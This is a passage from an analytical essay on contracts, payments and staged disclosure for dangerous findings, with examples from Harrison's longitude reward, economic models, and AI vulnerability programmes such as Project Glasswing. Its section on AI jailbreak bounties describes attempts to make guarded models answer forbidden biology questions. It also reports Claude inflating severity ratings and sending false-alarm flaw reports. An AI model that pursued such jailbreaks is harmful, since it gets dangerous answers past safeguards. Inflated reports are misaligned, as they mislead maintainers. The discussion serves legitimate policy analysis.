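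The risk of a false finding can deter a recipient from taking part. Suppose a genuine finding is worth 10 to the recipient, as before, and a false one is worth −5 because it delays a product for nothing. If the chance that the finding is genuine is *r*, the expected value of taking part is 10*r* − 5(1 − *r*), so the recipient should agree only if *r* is at least one third. A contract can require the holder to vouch for the finding and reveal failed attempts. But to check these claims, the recipient usually needs the test details and often the elicitation method, which are the parts the holder is most reluctant to share.

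### When silence should not be enforceable

A promise of silence can protect a holder that is misleading the public. If a developer announces that its model is safe and its auditor knows otherwise, an unconditional NDA bars the auditor from saying so. The FrontierMath contract is a milder example, since a confidentiality clause kept contributors from learning who would have access to their work.

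American law already makes some exceptions. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees, contractors and consultants who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a dangerous capability may not violate any law, so the Act may not protect someone who reports one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to covering such reports. It bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so outside auditors are not covered.

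Financial auditing offers a model for filling that gap. Under US securities law, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act must report it to the company's board if management fails to deal with it. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. If the board does not, the auditor must give the regulator its report, whether or not it resigns. An AI auditor's contract could similarly require it to warn the developer first, then the developer's board, and then a named government body if the danger remains.

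One objection to letting auditors report developers is that developers will show them less. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about reporting duties, and the objection should be taken seriously where sharing is voluntary. Limiting what the auditor may pass on reduces the problem. A government can usually decide whether to intervene without the elicitation method or a working attack, so the contract can keep those confidential in almost every case. An auditor that takes them straight to the press should get no protection.

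Whistleblower protection can also help the holder, because a recipient's employees are the people most likely to know that it has misused a finding. One commenter on the FrontierMath agreement observed that a legally binding promise would expose OpenAI to more risk than a spoken one if a whistleblower later revealed a breach. In the worked example, if protected reports raised the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty needed to deter a breach would fall from 30 to 15. A holder should therefore want the recipient's NDA with its staff to let them report misuse to the holder.

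## Payments, deposits and bounties

Money can make it costly for the recipient to break a promise, and it can compensate the holder for a disclosure that can't be undone. How well it does either depends largely on when it is paid.

### Before, after or in instalments

If the recipient pays before it sees the finding, the holder no longer risks going unpaid, but the recipient may be buying something false or something it already knows. Paying first also doesn't protect the finding afterwards. The recipient in the worked example still gains 6 by breaking its promise, because it has spent the money whether or not it keeps the promise.

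Payment afterwards moves the risk back to the holder, which then depends on a recipient that already has what it wanted.

The holder could instead pay the recipient to behave well. An upfront payment would again change nothing, so the reward has to depend on the recipient's conduct. The holder might promise yearly instalments for as long as no breach appears. Losing them would work like any other penalty, so at a detection probability of 0.2 they must add up to at least 30. The holder gains only 4 from a disclosure that goes well, so it could not afford even the 6 that would be enough if detection were certain. It makes more sense for the recipient to put up a deposit and get it back if it behaves well.

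### Harrison's reward

The clockmaker John Harrison dealt with the British government for almost forty years over the longitude reward. It paid him in advance, on disclosure and long afterwards. An Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's east–west position at sea. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the reward's commissioners agreed in 1737 to give him £500, half of it up front, to build an improved clock within two years. He finished on time but found a fundamental flaw, and the clock never went to sea. He spent 19 years on the next one, which also struggled to reach the accuracy he needed. The government, as the buyer, carried the risk in those years. Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, kept time within the Act's strictest limits on a voyage to Barbados in 1764.

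Before that voyage, Harrison had asked for a written assurance that success would earn him the reward without further trouble. In his angry 1767 pamphlet, *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, Harrison recalled that Lord Sandwich, then chair of the commissioners, had called such wording "mere Tautology". In May 1765 Parliament passed a new Act at the commissioners' request. Under it, Harrison would get £10,000 for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest of the reward, less earlier payments, once other makers could produce similar watches.

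When officials changed the terms, Harrison had shown that his watch worked but had not yet explained its mechanism. This doesn't quite fit the popular account, which Stephenson and colleagues follow, that officials changed the terms because he had already revealed his invention. He had spent most of his working life on the project, which weakened his position, but he still had a secret to sell. He explained the mechanism in August 1765 and received the certificate for the rest of his £10,000 about two months later.

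After that he had little to bargain with. The new Act did not specify how many more watches he had to make or how the commissioners, now known as the Board of Longitude, would test them. By Harrison's account, the Board took seven months to settle the number and another eleven to propose a test, which would begin with ten months in the hands of Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal. Maskelyne had promoted a rival method based on the Moon's position. The Board also kept H4, which Harrison wanted as a model for the copies, and refused to lend it to him even when he offered security.

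The £10,000 payment also failed to keep Harrison's explanation of his watch secret. Harrison wrote that the Board and its experts had promised "upon Honour" to keep the explanation to themselves, so that he could seek rewards from foreign governments. In less than a month, one of the experts, William Ludlam, had published an account of the watch in the newspapers. The Board itself published the details in 1767, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Sandwich Papers* confirms, while it was still demanding replicas.

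Harrison was not a neutral witness, and the Board had a reasonable case. Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers* explains that the commissioners accepted the result of the trial but wanted proof that others could understand and copy the watch. A single excellent watch made by an ageing craftsman could not meet the needs of a navy. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a dispute about testing, disclosure and replicability, along with accusations of self-interest.

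Linda Hall Library's *John Harrison* lists £4,315 in advances, the £10,000, and £8,750 that Parliament granted in 1773 after an appeal to George III. The total, £23,065, is more than the original reward, but Harrison waited eight years for the last part. A holder that agrees to payment afterwards should settle beforehand what counts as success, who will test it and by when. Splitting the reward also helped Harrison, since he would have got nothing in 1765 if all of it had depended on the copies.

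### Paying an inventor not to tell a competitor

An inventor who has given everything away can sometimes still get paid. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, study an inventor with little money and no patent, whose invention is easy to imitate. The argument runs as follows, with illustrative figures:

1. The inventor shows the whole invention, free of charge, to one of two competing firms. The firm can now see what it is worth.
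2. The firm could use the invention without paying. As the only user, it would earn 100.
3. The inventor can still go to the second firm. If both firms had the invention, each would earn 30, so the second firm would pay up to 30 for it.
4. The first firm would then lose 70. To prevent this, it offers the inventor about 30, on terms that make telling the second firm unprofitable.
5. The inventor accepts, because the second firm can't offer more.

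Anton and Yao call this a "blackmail" threat. They later stress, in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005), that the threat does not depend on spite. The first firm might doubt that an unpaid inventor would reveal the secret out of anger, but it has to believe the threat when the inventor would profit from carrying it out. The payment depends on how much the first firm goes on to earn, so the inventor has a continuing reason to stay quiet.

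The threat fails if competition would eliminate both firms' profits, because the second firm would then pay nothing. It also weakens as the inventor gets richer, because the first firm can then write a contract that makes the inventor pay if the market outcome is bad.

A more basic fault with using this method for dangerous findings is that the payment depends on a threat to spread harm. Suppose a lab has found a technique for getting useful pathogen advice from a widely available model. Each additional lab it tells could leak the technique. A responsible holder would not carry out the threat, and a recipient that knows this has no reason to pay. Payments would go to holders that recipients believe are reckless enough to carry it out. A holder might also be committing extortion, depending on how it words its demand.

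Also, the payment buys the holder's silence, but the holder needs the recipient's. The first firm has its own reason to keep quiet, since it wants to remain the only user. But it also wants to use the invention as much as it can, so the arrangement works against a promise to restrict use.

A holder can make a more acceptable threat by proposing to warn people who would reduce the danger, such as a regulator or the makers of the affected software, if the recipient fails to act by a certain date. This can help to secure a promise of action, provided the warning can leave out the dangerous method.

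### A stake from the seller

The inventor can also reveal part of an idea and sell the rest. Anton and Yao's *The Sale of Ideas* (2002) models a seller whose know-how would give a firm a probability *θ* of developing a new product. Without it, each of two competing firms succeeds with probability *α*. A firm earns *Π* if it alone succeeds, and nothing otherwise. The seller first shows both firms part of the know-how, which they can use freely and which raises each firm's probability of success to *r*. The firms then bid for the rest, which the seller reveals only to the winner.

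The deposit in this model comes from the seller. The winning contract pays the seller if the firm earns *Π* and takes a stake, *L*, from the seller if it does not. When *L* is smaller than *αΠ*, the seller does best in equilibrium by showing

*r* = *L*/*Π* + (1 − *L*/(*αΠ*))*θ*

and it can then expect to earn (*θ* − *α*)*L*/*α*. The table takes *Π* = 100, *α* = 0.4 and *θ* = 0.6. The last row is the limiting case, in which the seller shows the firms nothing they didn't already have.

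| Seller's stake *L* | Know-how shown for free, *r* | Seller's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 20 |

The more a seller can stake, the less it has to reveal to prove that it has a finding, and a seller with nothing to stake has to reveal the whole finding.

The stake makes exaggeration unprofitable. With *L* = 10, the seller receives about 46 if the winning firm succeeds alone and loses 10 otherwise. If the seller has know-how of 0.6, the winning firm succeeds alone with probability 0.27, so the seller expects to earn 5. A seller with know-how of only 0.55 could disclose all of it and pretend to have more, but it would expect to earn 3.75, the same as if it were honest. A seller with even less know-how cannot copy the disclosure.

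The holder of a finding could use a stake in the same way, to reassure a recipient that suspects exaggeration. In the earlier example, the recipient loses 5 if the finding is false. The holder could stake 5, payable to the recipient if the finding proves false. A recipient that can reliably spot a false finding would then lose nothing overall. Small research groups may struggle to raise the money. Anton and Yao suggest first selling any legally protected part of the idea, then staking the proceeds on the rest.

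Other features of the model are poorly suited to dangerous findings. The free sample goes to both competitors, with no limits on its use. Part of the winner's payment is for keeping the rest of the information from its rival. By Anton and Yao's formula, that part is a fraction *r* of the total, or 55 percent when *L* is 10. In a variant, the seller approaches only one firm privately and earns the same amount, but only because it could still go public, so some of the "blackmail" remains.

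### How large the recipient's deposit must be

A deposit from the seller shows that the seller has something worth buying, but it doesn't stop the buyer from misusing what they receive. Preventing misuse requires a deposit from the buyer.

At a detection probability of 0.2, the deposit must again be at least 30 to outweigh the temptation of 6. It must be larger if the judge sometimes finds an honest recipient in breach. If that happens 5 percent of the time, breaking the promise raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 15 percentage points, from 5 to 20 percent. The deposit must then be at least 6/0.15, or 40, and an honest recipient who deposits 40 loses 2 on average.

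| Honest recipients wrongly found in breach | Deposit needed | Average cost to an honest recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 |
| 12.5% | 80 | 10 |
| 15% | 120 | 18 |

An honest recipient gains 10 from the finding, so it should refuse to take part once the error rate passes 12.5 percent. If the judge is as likely to condemn honest recipients as dishonest ones, no deposit is large enough.

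Some recipients would refuse well before that point. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting skeptical buyers*, try to explain why people selling ideas often give up even their right to confidentiality. Buyers who doubt an idea's value are more willing to look at it if looking creates no legal risk. A holder that asks for 40 before showing anything will probably lose many skeptical recipients, including honest ones.

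**Judging a breach.** The holder is the obvious accuser, but it should not also be the judge. If it decides the case and keeps the forfeited deposit, it gains 40 from a false accusation, and the recipient is in much the same position as Harrison was with the Board. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove that motive, but it would also give the holder less reason to pay for an investigation. An independent judge would need access to the recipient's records and enough knowledge of the finding to recognise its use, so appointing one adds another person who cannot forget it.

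**How long to hold the deposit.** Holding a deposit for longer allows more time for breaches to surface, but also more time for an honest recipient to be wrongly found in breach. Suppose the chance of exposing a past breach is 20 percent each year, and the chance of wrongly finding an honest recipient in breach is 5 percent. A deposit held for one year would then need to be 40, while one held for five years would need to be only about 13.5. However, the amount an honest recipient loses on average would rise from 2 to about 3.

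Returning the money in instalments has a different drawback, because the deterrent shrinks with the balance. Suppose there are no mistakes and the recipient gets back a tenth of its original 30 each year. After five years 15 remains, which at a detection probability of 0.2 can deter a temptation of at most 3. That may be enough if the finding is an attack on software that most people have replaced by then. It would work poorly for a method of breaking encryption if adversaries have stored years of other people's messages.

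**Who can pay.** If one unit is worth $1 million, a deposit of 30 units is $30 million. A leading AI developer could afford that, but may also have far more to gain from misusing a finding. If a rival's elicitation method were worth $1 billion to it, the deposit would have to be $5 billion. A small auditor could not raise $30 million alone, and a bank guarantee could weaken the deterrent just as insurance could. Governments have the money, but officials who misused a finding would lose public money rather than their own.

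**Catastrophic harm.** To prevent a deliberate breach, a deposit only has to outweigh the temptation. In the example, 30 is enough whether a leak would do 1 unit of damage to outsiders or 100. A deposit could therefore deter some catastrophic misuse even though no sum could compensate for the harm. This works only if the person tempted cares about the recipient's money, which a spy on the recipient's staff would not.

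Accidental leaks are harder to deal with. If the probability of detection is 0.2, a recipient that accidentally leaks a finding loses an average of 6 from its deposit of 30. Better security that cut the chance of a leak by ten percentage points would therefore be worth only 0.6 to the recipient. If the holder loses 12 from a leak and outsiders lose 100, the same security is worth 11.2 to everyone else. The deposit would have to be 560 to make the recipient take the whole loss into account. Few recipients would agree to that, and the money would not undo the harm if a leak led to an epidemic.

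### Bounties and brokers

In practice, payments for sensitive findings mostly go to outside researchers who discover flaws in a company's product. The researcher is the holder of the finding, and the company is the recipient. Many software companies run *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay for reports of security flaws. Apple raised its top award to $2 million in 2025.

A bounty binds only the people who accept it, and gives others who later learn of the finding no reason to keep it secret. Microsoft learned of a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, through a researcher who won $100,000 for demonstrating it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that Microsoft later gave details to selected security companies so that they could prepare defences, and that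 attackers began probing SharePoint servers within hours. Microsoft suspected that someone in this early-warning network had misused the information despite an NDA.

Brokers buy software flaws to resell them, largely to governments that want to exploit them. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Buyers have often paid in instalments that stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw, so the seller loses money by telling the maker, or by selling the flaw again to someone who might expose it. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to paying for silence in instalments, but it also rewards the seller for leaving everyone else's phones vulnerable.

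AI developers' bounties are smaller and mainly concern *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that work on many questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early programme in which participants tried to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later one, with a higher top reward for defeating an unreleased version of the safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered similar sums for jailbreaks on dangerous biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward and made the programme private and ongoing.

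| Programme | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten forbidden questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many topics, with an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

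OpenAI chose its participants by invitation and application. Its terms for both the 2025 and April 2026 programmes put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under an NDA. The reward gives the researcher a reason to disclose, and the NDA requires the researcher to stay silent, but neither obliges the developer to repair anything. In ordinary software security, a researcher can put pressure on a slow company by threatening to publish. Signing an NDA this broad removes that option, so the researcher has good reason to ask for a repair date in the contract. Partial successes are riskier still for the researcher, because OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay for them.

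### Does payment create dangerous findings?

One objection to all such schemes is that they pay people to produce dangerous knowledge. A $50,000 prize may attract people who would not otherwise try to extract biological weapons advice from a model. Most of them will win nothing and keep whatever they learn. Some may later offer an improved method to a less careful buyer.

The reply is that a safeguard's weaknesses exist whether or not anyone pays to find them, and that people with worse intentions are already looking. The figures give this some support. In the programme with the $15,000 reward, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Had one succeeded, the prize would have come to at most $5 per hour of the group's work. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a later challenge drew 339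 participants and paid four teams a total of $55,000, or about $160 per participant. People evidently took part for reasons other than money, such as curiosity and reputation, and many would probably have tried to break some model anyway. A bounty gives them somewhere to report what they find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists this among its aims, describing a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

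This reply works for bounties on existing safeguards, where the developer sets the questions in advance and can vet participants. It is much weaker for an open offer to buy dangerous capability findings at prices that rise with the danger, because an AI developer could earn more by training a model to be better at designing pathogens and reporting the result. A government could avoid this by paying the cost of agreed tests plus a fixed fee, whatever the tests find.

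## Disclosing in stages

In a single exchange, one side risks losing the whole payment or the whole finding. The holder can reduce that risk by revealing the finding in parts, each only after the recipient has met a condition. This *staged disclosure* can secure payment, and a related use of deadlines can secure repairs, but neither does much to keep a recipient silent.

### A ladder of disclosure

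The layers of a finding suggest an order for the stages. A holder might use a ladder like this one:

| Step | What the recipient learns | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We found something", and roughly what it concerns | A named contact who can receive it securely |
| Summary | What the model can do and which systems are exposed | A signed promise of silence and a short list of readers |
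| Severity | How strong the capability is, with test results | A payment, a deposit or a date for the recipient's response |
| Method | How the holder measured the capability and drew it out | A security check, and delivery of whatever the recipient promised first |
| Full content | The working attack or protocol | A reason why the recipient cannot do its part without it |

Most recipients can stop partway up, since few of them need every layer.

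Anthropic discloses flaws that its models find in open-source software in stages. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) first posts only a date and a hash commitment, which fixes the content of the report without revealing it. After sending the full report to the software's maintainers, it adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. The maintainers already have the report by then, so this last stage affects only what the public learns.

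Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team publicly discloses the product, its maker and the deadline for disclosing the details within about a week of reporting a flaw.

Exaggeration matters most at the severity step, because the recipient uses the estimate to decide whether to continue. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, used Anthropic's records to compare Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

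### Selling information in small pieces

A seller may do better by selling information gradually, even when no contract protects either side. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) models a firm considering whether to hire an agent who may or may not be competent. The agent can prove her competence, but once she has, the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. She therefore takes a series of tests, and the firm pays her before each one. A competent agent passes every test, while an incompetent one passes some by luck.

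The same reasoning applies to a finding that may be genuine or false. Suppose that acting on a genuine finding earns the recipient 1, and acting on a false one costs it 1. If the recipient believes the finding is genuine with probability *p*, acting is worth 2*p* − 1, so it should act only if *p* is above one half. A test raises the recipient's belief to *p*′ if the finding passes and drops it to 0 if the finding fails. The finding passes with probability *p*/*p*′, so for any *p* of at least one half the test is worth

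(*p*/*p*′)(2*p*′ − 1) − (2*p* − 1) = 1 − *p*/*p*′

to the recipient. That is the most it will pay, and it has to pay before the test, because afterwards it already has the evidence. The table starts from *p* = 0.5 and ends in certainty.

| Number of tests | Total paid to a holder with a genuine finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 0.69 |

The recipient pays 0.50 on average in every row. In a single sale, a holder with a false finding is paid as much as one with a genuine finding, because the recipient pays before the test. In a gradual sale, a holder with a false finding usually fails a test partway through and loses the later payments, which leaves more for holders with genuine findings.

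The holder can also earn more by giving the first part away. If the recipient's belief starts at *p* = 0.25, one conclusive test sells for only 0.25. Suppose the holder first offers a free test that raises the belief to 0.5. The recipient still gains nothing by acting, so the free test is worth nothing to it, but the conclusive test now sells for 0.50.

Hörner and Skrzypacz conclude that the seller should give away part of the information and then sell the rest in small amounts. She still gets only part of the information's value unless a third party helps. Unlike the seller in Anton and Yao's model of partial disclosure, she doesn't have to stake any money.

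### A finding sold in ten pieces

Selling the content of a finding is harder than selling evidence that it is genuine, because handing over the content leaves the holder worse off. Suppose a finding is worth 10 to a partner lab and the price is 8. The holder divides it into ten pieces, each worth 1 to the lab, and charges 0.8 for each. Handing over each piece also gives the holder an expected loss of 0.3, because the lab might leak it.

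In a single exchange, whoever goes first can lose everything. If the exchange is split into ten pieces, at most 0.8 is at risk at a time, whether the lab pays first or the holder delivers first.

The order still matters. The table compares what each side gains by cheating with what it loses when the exchange stops.

| Piece | If the lab pays first, what the holder saves by keeping the piece | What the holder then loses | If the holder delivers first, what the lab saves by not paying | What the lab then loses |
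|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The exchange works better here if the lab pays first, because the holder then has good reason to keep delivering until the tenth piece. If the holder delivers first, the lab does better by walking away after the seventh, even if it expects the rest of the exchange to go smoothly.

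The tenth piece is a problem in either order. Once the lab has paid for it, the holder saves 0.3 by keeping it and loses nothing. The lab can foresee this, so it won't pay for the tenth piece. The ninth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each piece back to the first. If both sides reason this way, they never start. Hörner and Skrzypacz's model avoids this problem because the agent loses nothing by taking a test, so she may as well take the last one.

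A small outside restraint can make the whole sequence work. If the holder would lose slightly more than 0.3 in reputation by cheating, it will deliver the tenth piece, and the lab can then safely pay for all ten. A single sale with payment in advance would need a restraint of more than 3. Staging still requires some trust, but in this example only a tenth as much.

The holder can also put the dangerous material in the middle and end with something useful but harmless, such as advice on repairs. Hiding the number of pieces is less effective, because the holder still knows which piece is last and can still be tempted to cheat. Hiding the number could keep a lab that pays after delivery from withholding payment, but only if the lab always believed there was at least an 80 percent chance of another piece.

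### Fixing the terms as more comes out

Each new disclosure may also give the recipient a reason to rewrite the agreement. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies how an expert can reveal what she knows without making herself worse off. In the paper's example, an investor relies on a broker who knows about assets and risks that the investor has never considered. After the broker reveals something, the investor proposes a new contract, but the old one stands unless the broker accepts the change.

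| What the broker reveals | Investor's payoff | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Everything at once | 5 | 1 |
| A new asset only | 3 | 2 |
| The asset, then an exchange-rate risk, with a veto over new terms | 4 | 3 |

(The last row follows from Piermont's payoff tables. The contract printed in his text at that point would give the investor only 2.)

Without the veto, the broker would stop after revealing the asset, because if she went on, the investor would choose the contract that gives him 5 and her 1. With the veto, she can reveal everything, and both end up better off than if she had stopped. She still gains by disclosing gradually, because each accepted contract sets a floor for the next.

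Piermont proves that any procedure that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one with this veto. If the recipient can't commit to leaving the old terms in place, no procedure can guarantee full disclosure. He doubts that a politician drafting a law could credibly give a scientific adviser such a veto. Parliament's Act of 1765, which replaced the terms of John Harrison's reward without his consent, supports this doubt.

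A holder could ask for a similar clause at the summary step, so that its later disclosures can't change the agreed payment or repair date without its consent. The recipient doesn't have to guess what the holder will reveal later, because Piermont shows that a cautious recipient should propose the best terms it can at each step, as if the holder had nothing more to reveal.

### After the last stage

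Both models are about getting information from a seller or an expert, and neither offers a way to restrain what the recipient does with it later. Once the lab has every piece, its temptation to break its promise of silence is still 6, as in the earlier worked example, and the holder has nothing left to withhold.

Staging offers a little protection during disclosure. After receiving five of the ten pieces, the lab still expects to gain 1 from the rest, which it would lose if the holder discovered a leak. But if the holder has a 0.2 chance of discovering a leak, the expected loss is only 0.2. A lab that plans to misuse the finding can also comply fully until it has every piece.

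A patient, dishonest recipient can behave well in the early stages, so good behaviour then is weak evidence of honesty. The early stages are more useful for detecting carelessness. If the summary turns up in a newspaper, the holder can stop before revealing the method.

### Findings that do not divide

Some findings are useless until they are complete. Suppose nine parts of an attack do nothing without the tenth. After buying nine parts, the lab has spent 7.2, and the holder can demand up to 10 for the last. The lab could pay 17.2 in total for something worth 10. This is hold-up by the holder, and a lab that foresees it won't buy the first part.

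In other cases, a skilled recipient can pay 0.8 for the first part, work out the rest from it and leave. AI has made this more likely. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero treats the delay as zero, which she calls an imperfect but reasonable model. A patch that once revealed only part of a finding may now reveal nearly all of it.

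A rival lab with a strong model could probably reconstruct the method from a good summary. Before sending a summary, the holder could give it to a model without access to the finding and test how much of the method the model can reconstruct. If it succeeds, sending the summary effectively discloses the method too, so the two are a single stage.

The holder of a finding can sometimes disclose evidence for it in stages even when the finding itself can't be divided. The recipient could choose a series of test targets, and the holder could show its model breaking them one at a time without explaining how. Hörner and Skrzypacz's argument applies directly to such a series, because each success makes it less likely that the holder's claim is false.

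### How a deadline presses for repair

Computer security uses staging differently. A researcher who finds a flaw usually gives the vendor the full details at once, keeps them from everyone else, and promises to publish after a fixed period, typically 90 days. The vendor can't prevent publication by refusing to cooperate. The researcher's leverage comes from what the public doesn't yet know, so the researcher keeps it even after telling the vendor everything.

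The deadline enforces the vendor's promise to repair the flaw. Suppose a repair costs the vendor 2, and publication of an unrepaired flaw would cost it 10 in lost customers and emergency work. The vendor should make the repair if it believes there is more than a 20 percent chance that the researcher will publish. A promise of silence needs less enforcement because the vendor usually wants the flaw kept quiet too.

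Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85 percent of 154 Project Zero flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 that were both filed and fixed since October 2014. Security Magazine puts the share at 97.7 percent for all reports by the time the team revised its policy for 2020. The 2015 figures leave out flaws that were still open, and none of the figures measures how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline. Still, compliance was high enough to suggest that vendors took the deadline seriously.

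Project Zero had been giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix existed, and would shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Her main reason was that attackers are increasingly likely to find the same flaws themselves, which makes secrecy less useful.

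Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the disclosure period would fall from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports sent from January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

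Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unrepaired flaws. They also feared that a harsh deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that companies that couldn't meet it would stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change partly for these reasons. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins criticizes the new policy and predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". A deadline can push a reluctant vendor to spend money on fixes, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to make them.

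### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human help. In April the company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations under a programme named Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

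These partners mostly looked for flaws in their own software, so the party that held a finding was often the one that had to fix the flaw. At first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to the usual rules of responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality.

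By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can't tell how many of those the partners repaired. They can see more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, for which Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
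| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the outside review, and some may be false alarms.

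Human effort was the bottleneck from the start. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported by then. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Critics doubted the results and the evidence for them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier objected that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in September. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

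The criticism about false reports is fair, because checking them takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs. The claim that repairs had stalled is weaker, because the ledger lags behind the dashboard. The dashboard's count of repaired flaws rose from the 421 that Garrity noted in September to 629 in November. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates is also misleading, since Anthropic hadn't told maintainers about most of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the figures, and notes that they leave out the partners' own repairs.

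A holder that moves slowly through the stages of disclosure may find that its information is no longer secret by the last one, even if nobody leaks it. By September, 18 of the flaws Anthropic had publicly detailed turned out to have been repaired before it reported them. Duplicates in the ledger then rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, by VulnCheck's count. Some of this increase may be bookkeeping, but it is consistent with many people now finding the same flaws.

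Anthropic hasn't always carried out its threat to publish on time. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that maintainers would get another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension probably protected users, but it gave maintainers reason to doubt the next deadline.

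The company now stages access to its models as well. In October it merged Glasswing into a three-tier programme, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Each tier requires its own vetting, and the US government helps review applicants for the highest. In a test of multistage hacking, Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of 50 attempts with ordinary access, 4 under the defenders' tier and 34 under the tier for authorised attack testing.

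### When publishing would be catastrophic

A threat to publish works only if the vendor believes it. Suppose carrying out the threat is worth 5 units to the researcher, because other vendors will then take its deadlines seriously. If the researcher counts harm to users as its own, it will publish when publication would do 3 units of harm but not when publication would do 100, and the vendor knows this. The threat may therefore be weakest against the vendor with the most dangerous flaw.

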